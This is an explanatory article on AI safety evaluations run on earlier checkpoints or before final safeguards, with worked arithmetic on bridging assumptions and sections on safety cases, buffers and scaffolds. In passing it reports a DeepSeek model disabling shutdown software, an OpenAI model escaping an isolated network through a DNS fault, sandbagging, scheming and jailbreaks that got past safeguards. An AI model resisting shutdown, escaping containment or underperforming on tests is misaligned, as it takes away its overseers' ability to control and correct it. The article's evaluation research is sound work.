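# AI safety evaluations run before their required conditions are in place

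## What a safety evaluation assumes

A safety evaluation is one or more tests that developers, governments or outside researchers run on an AI system to find out whether it could cause serious harm. The result supports a claim about the system people will use only if certain conditions held during the test. The testers must have had the right version of the model, with the right protections switched on or off, and an environment that worked as its builders described, and enough time.

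OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024 after running some of the safety tests on a slightly earlier version. The system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, listed results for a "near-final" version and for the version of 5 December. Between the two, OpenAI trained the model further, which made it better at following instructions and keeping to a requested format. OpenAI considered these changes incremental because the base model stayed the same, and decided that the earlier results on dangerous capabilities still applied. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that those tests ran on a version that was worse at following instructions, and that they were meant to certify that the model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, concluded that the card described a model substantially worse than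 the one users received.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the difference between the tested and released versions mattered, but changes like this can affect scores. A model that misreads a task or answers in the wrong format scores below its real ability. Training that fixes these problems can raise the score without teaching the model anything new about the subject being tested, such as biology. A reassuring score could therefore have been correct for the tested version but too low for the released one.

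### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. The developer first collects and cleans training data. Pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, then produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines that model with worked examples and rewards. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. During system integration, engineers add filters, tools and other software around the model. The developer then deploys the system and, in the final stage, keeps updating it.

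Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testers can work on any of them. The release version is the model together with the settings, tools and safeguards that users will get. It does not exist until late in development, so earlier tests cover only a part of it or an earlier version.

A company's staff usually use a new model for practical work before its public release, which can give the model more access than it had in training. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's procedures, OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

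Most safety tests have traditionally taken place in the weeks before public release. In January 2025, the evaluation group METR, which tests models for several developers, criticised this practice in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argued that a test just before release can protect the public from malicious users but comes too late to catch misuse by staff or a model that misbehaves during training.

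Developers have since moved some of their testing earlier. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes companies that test throughout development instead of relying on one assessment before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. A point that a model may pass only after stated tests and a review is called a gate. Outside evaluators are also starting earlier. Goodfire, one of the four groups in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, will analyse models during training runs.

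Early and repeated testing also has a drawback, because developers use the results to steer training. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude 4 models. If a company runs the same tests on many checkpoints, adjusts the training after each round, and stops when most of the tests pass, the released checkpoint will pass most of them by construction. nostalgebraist inferred the stopping rule, which Anthropic had not stated. Wherever a developer works this way, a pass is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in situations outside the test set.

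### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best. This help, called elicitation, consists of prompting, tools, fine-tuning (a little extra training) and repeated attempts. Developers use the result to decide how strong the safeguards must be. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believed that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find unreported security flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Under OpenAI's own rules, this finding called for stronger safeguards.

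A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do in a given situation. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, and in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Results like these help a developer decide how much freedom to give an agent and what to correct in the next round of training.

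A safeguard test measures whether protections such as refusal training, monitoring, and classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers) prevent misuse or harm. The test informs the decision about whether a model with a dangerous ability can be released to the public with those protections. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

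Writers use the term "safety evaluation" differently. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and distinguishes these from capability tests. Bengio and colleagues include both capabilities and propensities in safety-focused evaluation. A reader told only that a model "passed its safety evaluations" therefore needs to know which kind the writer meant.

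### Four groups of conditions

A safety evaluation assumes that the tested model represents the one people will use, including its settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it runs more computation in parallel when it answers. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI treated the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. The assumption is reasonable for some tests but weak for others, because extra computation is more likely to raise a score on a hard hacking task than to change whether a model refuses a plainly harmful request.

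A safety evaluation assumes that the safeguards it tests are the ones that will be used. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem then kept AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI said that its own external red-teaming (attacks by people hired to find weaknesses) had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the public had only the company's word for this. Internal use raises the same problem, since staff may work with a model that lacks the public product's safeguards. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that developers had often not deployed internal safeguards at all.

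A safety evaluation assumes that its test environment works as described. Above all, it assumes containment, meaning that technical limits keep the model from reaching systems outside the test. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a fault in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access from a supposedly isolated network. ITHome reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This happened in a training run, but the same fault in a test would endanger outside systems and make the score unreliable, because a model with internet access can look up answers. The environment also has to be realistic. Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so its behaviour in normal use might differ.

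Testers need enough time and good enough tools to bring out what the model can do. AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists both facts. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and similar documents, and miclchen spot-checked it, so a planner should confirm any entry before relying on it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Among recent models on the list, GPT-5 had the longest documented window. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release and spent three of those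 weeks on the evaluation.

The number of days spent testing is a poor guide to an evaluation's quality without details of the set-up. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore records which tools the model could use, what software let it act step by step, and whether testers had a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse requests.

### How the claim sets the conditions

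No single list of conditions suits every test. A planner has to begin with the sentence that the result is meant to support.

| Claim | Version | Safeguards | Environment | Time and elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | At least as able as the release version | Off, wherever they would hide ability | Working tasks and all useful tools | Best available elicitation and many attempts |
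| The model tends not to behave harmfully | The release version, with its safety training finished | As in the use that the claim covers | Hard to tell from real use | Many varied situations |
| The safeguards stop misuse | The release version | Exactly those that will run | The access that a real attacker would have | Skilled attackers with time to adapt |

Capability tests and safeguard tests often need different versions of a model. If a model refuses to help with a hacking task, the tester still does not know whether it could have done the work, and someone may later get around the refusal. Capability testers therefore often ask for a version without refusals. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. A safeguard test on a railfree model would be pointless because the safeguards are missing. Because the two tests answer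 separate questions, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls on companies to publish results from before and after they apply safeguards.

If testers watch a model complete a dangerous task under fair rules, they have shown that this version can do it, even if they had only a few days. But the claim that it cannot do the task needs every condition in the table's top row. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to make such assumptions explicit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case as an aspiration.

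### Premature, incomplete and out-of-date evaluations

An evaluation is premature when testers run it before one of its conditions is in place. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 was sound evidence about the safeguards it attacked, but premature as evidence about the safeguards at launch. Testers can wait or repeat the test once the condition holds, though developers sometimes argue that a repeat is unnecessary. In its *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI reported that it ran red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final checkpoint and every other test on the final model. It judged that the risk recommendations from the earlier work remained valid, and readers can see which results depend on that judgment. xAI ran all the evaluations in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a near-final checkpoint, so every result depends on a similar argument. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026),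 xAI reported results on the final deployed checkpoint unless it stated otherwise, though the outside testers of its refusal policy had worked on an early snapshot.

An incomplete evaluation leaves out tests or effort that its conclusion needs, and someone has to do that missing work because waiting won't fix it. GPT-5.4 Pro is a possible example. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that OpenAI released Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that no public safety tests of Pro could be found. The post allows that OpenAI might have tested Pro privately, and it considers catastrophic risk highly unlikely, largely because existing protections such as classifiers also covered the new model. It objects to the release of the model without published evidence.

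An out-of-date evaluation once met its conditions but no longer does. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep fine-tuning models after release and connecting them to new sources of information, and any such change can make the system in use differ from the one tested. Containment can also go out of date, because a barrier that stopped one model may not stop a more capable successor. OpenAI says it has its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems to check that the barriers still hold.

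An evaluation can have more than one of these faults. A hurried test of an early checkpoint is both premature and incomplete. Repeating it on the release version with the same three-day limit would fix the timing but leave the test incomplete.

### The evaluation gap

An evaluation that meets all its conditions can still mislead. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict its real-world usefulness or risk.

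Many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, which inflates its score. In experiments, models have also performed below their ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models can also score well on benchmarks and behave badly in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another study examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had strong benchmark results and found unsafe or ambiguous answers.

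Testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, researchers got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Test scores often overstate how useful a system will be at work, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. The greater concern with dangerous abilities is that tests understate them, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, and Fangcun's warning about DeepSeek's model suggests that the problem remained in October 2026.

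## What a pass shows when a condition is missing

To get from a pass on the tested system to a claim about the one that people will use, a developer needs an argument with a middle step:

1. The tested safeguards blocked every attack that the testers tried.
2. The safeguards in the public product will respond to those attacks in the same way.
3. The public product will therefore block those attacks.

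The middle line is the bridging assumption that the tested and deployed systems are alike in the respect the claim depends on. If the developer replaces the safeguards after the test, that assumption loses its support, so the pass alone no longer supports the claim. The missing condition leaves the claim unsupported until someone tests the new safeguards or finds other evidence, but the claim may still be true, because the new safeguards may work better than the old ones. A failed test would be evidence against it.

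*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why testers cannot skip the assumption that test requests resemble those users send. A model might give harmful answers to only one kind of request. If that kind is very rare in the test but makes up most of what users send, the model can pass thousands of trials and still fail most of the time in use. The test results alone therefore set no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

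*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) also describes a large gap in practice, where language models achieved 95% in an evaluation but 34% in deployment. The paper separates assumptions about the task (whether the test conversations resemble real ones) from assumptions about the outcome (whether the scoring tracks real-world results). A developer who has written down both knows which assumptions to check when a model performs worse in deployment than in the evaluation.

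Combining two evaluations requires further assumptions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) considers predicting the quality of finished work from one result about drafts and another about human review. The prediction holds only if both results apply to the same population and review works the same way on equally good drafts from different systems. Neither study alone establishes these conditions. A developer who combines a capability test of one checkpoint with a safeguard test of another has the same problem.

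### Early warnings and early passes

If testers find that an early checkpoint can break into a well-defended network, they know that the model can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's abilities. The finding is still a warning about the release version, because later training usually adds ability and refusal training may only hide an ability without removing it.

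If the checkpoint fails instead, the testers learn much less. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they brought out its best performance. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

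An early failure is even weaker evidence about the release version, because the model will keep changing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on a set of maths problems. After further training of the same kind, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best run from the later one reached 55.0%.

Scores can also rise steeply between stages of training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that a model for maths and online search went from 35.83% to 74.12% on the MATH-500 benchmark during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, with three passes through the fine-tuning data for the final checkpoint and two for the earlier ones, which may explain part of the rise. The result shows how quickly a low score can go out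 of date, though maths scores do not measure how fast dangerous abilities grow.

Testers can learn more from an early checkpoint if they measure its potential as well as its current score. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints on increasing amounts of data to see how efficiently each one improved, and also tested them in several formats and kept the best result.

A low early score would be more reassuring if testers knew which simpler skill always appears before the dangerous one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) identifies such a precursor for a very simple ability, continuing a repeated sequence. In three families of language models, a mechanism that tracks the previous word or word fragment formed before the models could do this. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that dangerous abilities will emerge in such a clear order, because a precursor could appear at the same time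 as the ability it is supposed to predict. Models can also lose abilities. One of the small models in the forecasting study partly lost the mechanism for continuing sequences late in training, so even a finding that a model has an ability can occasionally become out of date.

Early warnings usually remain valid. Behaviour tests are the main exception, because developers deliberately train bad behaviour out of their models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. Extra training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An early report of scheming may therefore no longer describe the release version, but someone has to repeat the test to find out.

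Righetti, whose argument appears in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), seems to reverse the asymmetry. On this view, a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that does show it isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. If the test is much easier than causing the harm, and the elicitation is good, a low score is reassuring about the version tested, but it is weak evidence about a version with months of further training.

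Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty by treating capability results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

### Why more trials may not help

Some rough arithmetic shows how much a doubtful bridging assumption matters. The figures are illustrative.

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. Under the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, or 0.1% per trial here. A system with that failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no participant in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that they must also ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked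 for side effects.

The developer then changes the system. Staff judge that there is a 90% chance that the deployed system still matches the tested one, and that it would fail 5% of the time if it did not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining such figures:

failure rate in use = (chance of a match × failure rate if the systems match) + (chance of a mismatch × failure rate if they do not)

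= (0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.10 × 5%)

= 0.09% + 0.50% = 0.59%

Most of the combined figure comes from the possible mismatch. Ten times as many trials would lower the upper bound for the tested system to 0.01%, but the combined figure would fall only to about 0.51%. If the developer instead kept the original 3,000 trials and raised the chance of a match from 90% to 99%, the combined figure would fall to about 0.15%. So checking what changed between the two versions would be a better use of time than running more trials on the old one.

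Ord and colleagues devised the formula for scientific reports on possible catastrophes. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. An estimate close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. A failure rate of 0.1% also has much more room to rise than to fall.

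The combined figure of 0.59% mixes a statistical confidence bound from the trials (0.1%) with two probabilities that someone judged (90% and 5%). It is useful for showing which doubt matters most, but it is neither a 95% upper bound nor a best estimate, and a developer should not publish it as either.

A more cautious method avoids guessing how badly a mismatched system would perform. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) treat every probability as a degree of belief. If an expert has a doubt of *x* that the failure rate is below *y*, then the chance of failure on a randomly chosen use is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. For an expert who is 90% sure that the rate is below 0.1% and makes no further claim, the worst case is about 10.1%. The difference between 10.1% and 0.59% comes almost entirely from the guess that a mismatched system would fail only 5% of the time.

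The trials also have to be independent, and many are not. Test builders often write families of prompts from a shared template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts in each family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test set gives only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The 3,000 trials would then be equivalent to roughly 880 independent ones. Similarly, when an expert sends 100 probes and adjusts each one based on the last answer, they count as one trial.

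Even independent trials are more useful for common failures than for rare ones. Kaur calculated how well a test with 520 prompts could distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. When the higher rate was 1%, a result with no harmful answers was strong evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate should have failed about five times. When the higher rate was 0.1%, the same result was weak evidence, and a single harmful answer carried 1.7 times as much evidence.

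### Recording assumptions in a safety case

A developer can use a safety case to state the bridging assumption and defend it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, for instance a limit on the yearly probability of a disaster. The arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds.

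The scope should specify the model, its safeguards and who will have access to it. It should also list which later changes the case covers and which would require a new one. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a case for a current model, the developer allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some further training, and has to prepare a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that a developer who claims a model is incapable of serious harm needs a large safety buffer, because later modifications may make the model more capable.

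A good case also records what would void it. Engineers who use Assurance 2.0, a method for building such cases, call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. A completed case lists the defeaters its builders have answered (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Assurance 2.0*, 2020). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all new cyberattacks within one day. If someone raises a defeater against the evidence for this claim, the developer can refute it, fix the problem or accept what remains as a residual doubt. The case fails if the doubt is significant and the developer can do none of these.

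The main argument for safety cases is that they require developers to explain why their evidence is sufficient. Readers given only test scores have to supply the assumption that links those scores to a conclusion about safety. In a safety case, the developer presumes the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise, which makes gaps easier to find. If a safeguard later stops working, reviewers can trace which claims depended on it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also report an older criticism that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.

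In 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticized how frontier AI developers make safety cases. In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, engineers build the safety case from the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Frontier AI developers concentrate on the decision to deploy, and argue mainly that the system is safe because they could not find problems at that point. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They warn that a safety case without this history can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

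This criticism applies more to how developers use safety cases than to the method itself. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release, and OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training. Starting early matters especially for premature evaluations, because if the developer writes down the conditions before testing begins, the testers can still ask for a different checkpoint or wait for the final safeguards. If the developer starts the case in launch week, it can only record that the testers did neither.

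*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier model developers do not give companies that build products on their models a safety case for the underlying model. A company that adds new tools to the model therefore cannot check which of the developer's assumptions those tools might break.

### Which differences matter

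A safety evaluation does not need to match deployment exactly. No test does, and a developer might object that critics could dismiss any evaluation as premature if an exact match were required. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about scientific models, which need only be adequate for their purpose. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for many calculations, although it fails for electrons in atoms. For a safety evaluation, the differences that matter are those that could change the decision.

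In the illustrative example, a developer who would release the system at any failure rate below 1% could accept the estimate of 0.59%, provided that the judgments behind it were sound. If the limit were 0.2%, no number of extra trials on the old version would be enough, because the possible mismatch alone contributes 0.5%. A short test of the release version might help more. If 300 independent trials on it produced no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1%, without assuming that the two versions match.

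Whether a difference matters also depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that they had little in common. This is a serious problem for a claim about ordinary use, but it may not be for a claim about deliberate attacks, since the benchmarks contain prompts written to resemble attacks. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

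Sometimes nobody can say whether a difference between testing and general use matters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that developers often cannot justify assumptions about everything users will type in open-ended conversation. The paper suggests testing plausible scenarios and making narrower claims. A developer could then say that the model refused in the tested scenarios, without giving a failure rate for general use.

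### A template for recording conditions

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state the claim first and then the assumptions that connect the measurement to it. In its example, California published reports of how often self-driving test cars disengaged from automated driving, but companies tested on different routes and in different conditions, so no one could tell from the counts whose cars were safer.

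Before the test, the planner fills in one copy of the template below for each condition. Readers should treat a condition as missing until someone has completed its check.

| Entry | What to write | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence that the result will support | The public product blocks the jailbreaks in the test set |
| Condition | What must be true for the result to support the claim | The tested classifier and its settings are the ones that run at launch |
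| Differences that matter | Changes that could alter the decision | A new classifier version or a higher threshold for blocking; a new refusal message would not matter |
| Verification | Who checks the condition, how and when | An engineer outside the test team compares the launch settings with the test log on the day before release |
| If the condition fails | What happens to the claim, and who acts | The safety lead withdraws the claim and delays release until testers have repeated the attacks on the launch version |
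| Expiry | What would void the result later | Any change to the classifier, or a new jailbreak that works on the public product |

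## Testing the release version or an earlier one

A developer who wants to avoid releasing a dangerous model can test the exact version that users will get, or test a similar, earlier version and act on a score well below the level thought dangerous, so that the release version is very unlikely to reach that level. The gap between these two scores is called the safety buffer.

Testing the release version requires the fewest assumptions, because there is no later training that could change the result. It is also the natural choice for behaviour tests and safeguard tests. A dangerous ability usually grows as training continues, so a developer testing an earlier version can estimate how much growth to allow for. But a model's tendency to deceive may rise or fall with the next round of training, and nobody can set a sensible margin for an unfinished classifier.

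Testing the release version is difficult because it exists only near the end of development, when a delay is most disruptive. If the tests need four weeks and the launch is two weeks away, the developer has to postpone the launch, shorten the tests or rely on results from an earlier checkpoint. Outside testers have even less time and may get access for only a few days.

An earlier test with a buffer gives the developer time to respond. If a checkpoint comes close to a dangerous level in March, engineers can strengthen security and build safeguards before the model is finished in June. METR recommended in 2025 that developers emphasize earlier testing and forecasting of model capabilities more, instead of adding more tests before deployment. But the buffer depends on a forecast of how fast the model will improve. If the model improves faster than expected, it may pass the dangerous level before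 anyone tests it again.

OpenAI released o1 after running some tests on a near-final checkpoint, an approach that had the weaknesses of both strategies. The tests did not cover the version that users received, and OpenAI's argument for relying on them did not include a safety buffer for later changes. On some capability tests, the checkpoint scored below o1-preview, an earlier and generally weaker release. When a new model scores below its predecessor, testers should suspect a problem with the checkpoint or the elicitation and find the cause before treating the low score as reassuring.

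### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has used a safety buffer since it published its first safety framework in 2024. Under that version, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It also aimed to test them after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The buffer had to be large enough to cover any capabilities a model might gain between tests.

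OpenAI's first framework set a shorter interval, calling for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary. Google DeepMind's sixfold interval contains about 2.6 doublings, so its buffer had to cover considerably more growth between rounds of tests.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company assesses a new frontier model against these levels before the model's first external release. It also sets an alert threshold for each level, which flags that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can be based on test scores, expert judgment and other information.

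When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually includes stronger security or deployment safeguards. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. The framework therefore uses both strategies, with a full assessment before a new model's first release and a buffer for later versions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of the company's newest model against the critical levels.

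The main criticism is that the framework's account of alert thresholds does not give the size of the buffer. The account also omits the fixed intervals of 2024, so outsiders cannot check whether the buffer covers the time between assessments. The company may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be a sensible correction to a threshold that was too low, but without a published buffer size, outsiders cannot tell a correction from a weakening.

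A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the update overall but objected that it still relies on internal judgment and does not explain when or how outside experts would take part. The 2026 version also introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical levels and mark significant rather than severe harm. The reviewer clarified that these are separate danger levels, not a buffer for the critical ones.

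Other companies are similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The size of a buffer depends on that definition, because a company that accepts a 10% chance of overshooting a dangerous level needs a smaller buffer than one that accepts 1%. Stelling and colleagues also argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

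Because a single figure may not suit biology, hacking and AI research alike, a company could publish, for each field, the growth rate it assumes and the longest time it will leave between tests. Outsiders could then work out the buffer themselves.

### What changes before release

A checkpoint can differ from the release version because of further training, new tools, different software around the model, more computation per answer, or fine-tuning for a special purpose.

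Training can continue until shortly before launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, says that these checkpoints differed slightly from the deployed model. SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the deployed model and report any differences as needed. This is a good way to handle a late change, because readers know which results are provisional and who will check them.

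Training may also continue after launch. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores published at launch. A model that kept learning from its users would need checking even more often.

If a developer gives a model a new tool after testing it, the earlier score may be too low for every task where that tool helps. In one test of GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI asked the model which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, and gave it three-dimensional structure files, a computer and a browser. Without these tools, the test would have measured only what the model could work out on its own.

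### The software around the model

A scaffold is software that organises a model's work. It may let the model act step by step or split a task among several copies of the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores measured on a model alone still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold.

The study covered six models from different companies, in the versions available in February 2026. Each answered questions from four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it) and whether the model refused harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The models first received the questions directly and then through each of three scaffolds:

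- With ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- With a critic, a second copy of the model reviewed the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once.
- With map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the answers.

The analysis included 60,112 scored responses. Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two percentage points as practically equivalent. The results for ReAct and the critic fell within that margin, but the 7.3-point drop under map-reduce exceeded it.

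These averages don't show the large differences between models. The table gives each model's safety score for direct answers and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct answers | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
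| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks only) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The models differed even more on single benchmarks. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A planner therefore cannot subtract a scaffold's average effect from a new model's score.

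Part of the drop under map-reduce may come from the measurement rather than from less safe behaviour. Three of the four benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and when the scaffold split a question it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies working on the parts treated it as open-ended. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without options. The models scored 94.3% with options and 99.2% without on the bias benchmark, and 33.7% with options and 53.3% without on the sycophancy benchmark. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, which could account for some of the gap.

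Real users seldom send multiple-choice questions, so a drop caused by lost answer options might never appear in a product. The study also used simple scaffolds, without web search or other features of commercial agents, and it did not test dangerous abilities such as hacking. Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also the main model used to build the test software, but the drop under map-reduce was still 5.6 points when Gringras excluded its results. The study is good evidence that a scaffold can change a safety score by an amount nobody could have predicted from the direct test, but weaker evidence that scaffolds make models less safe.

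### More computing effort per answer

OpenAI generally used GPT-5.5's safety results as a proxy for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, the setting that uses more computation on each answer. When it tested Pro separately, some scores differed from GPT-5.5's.

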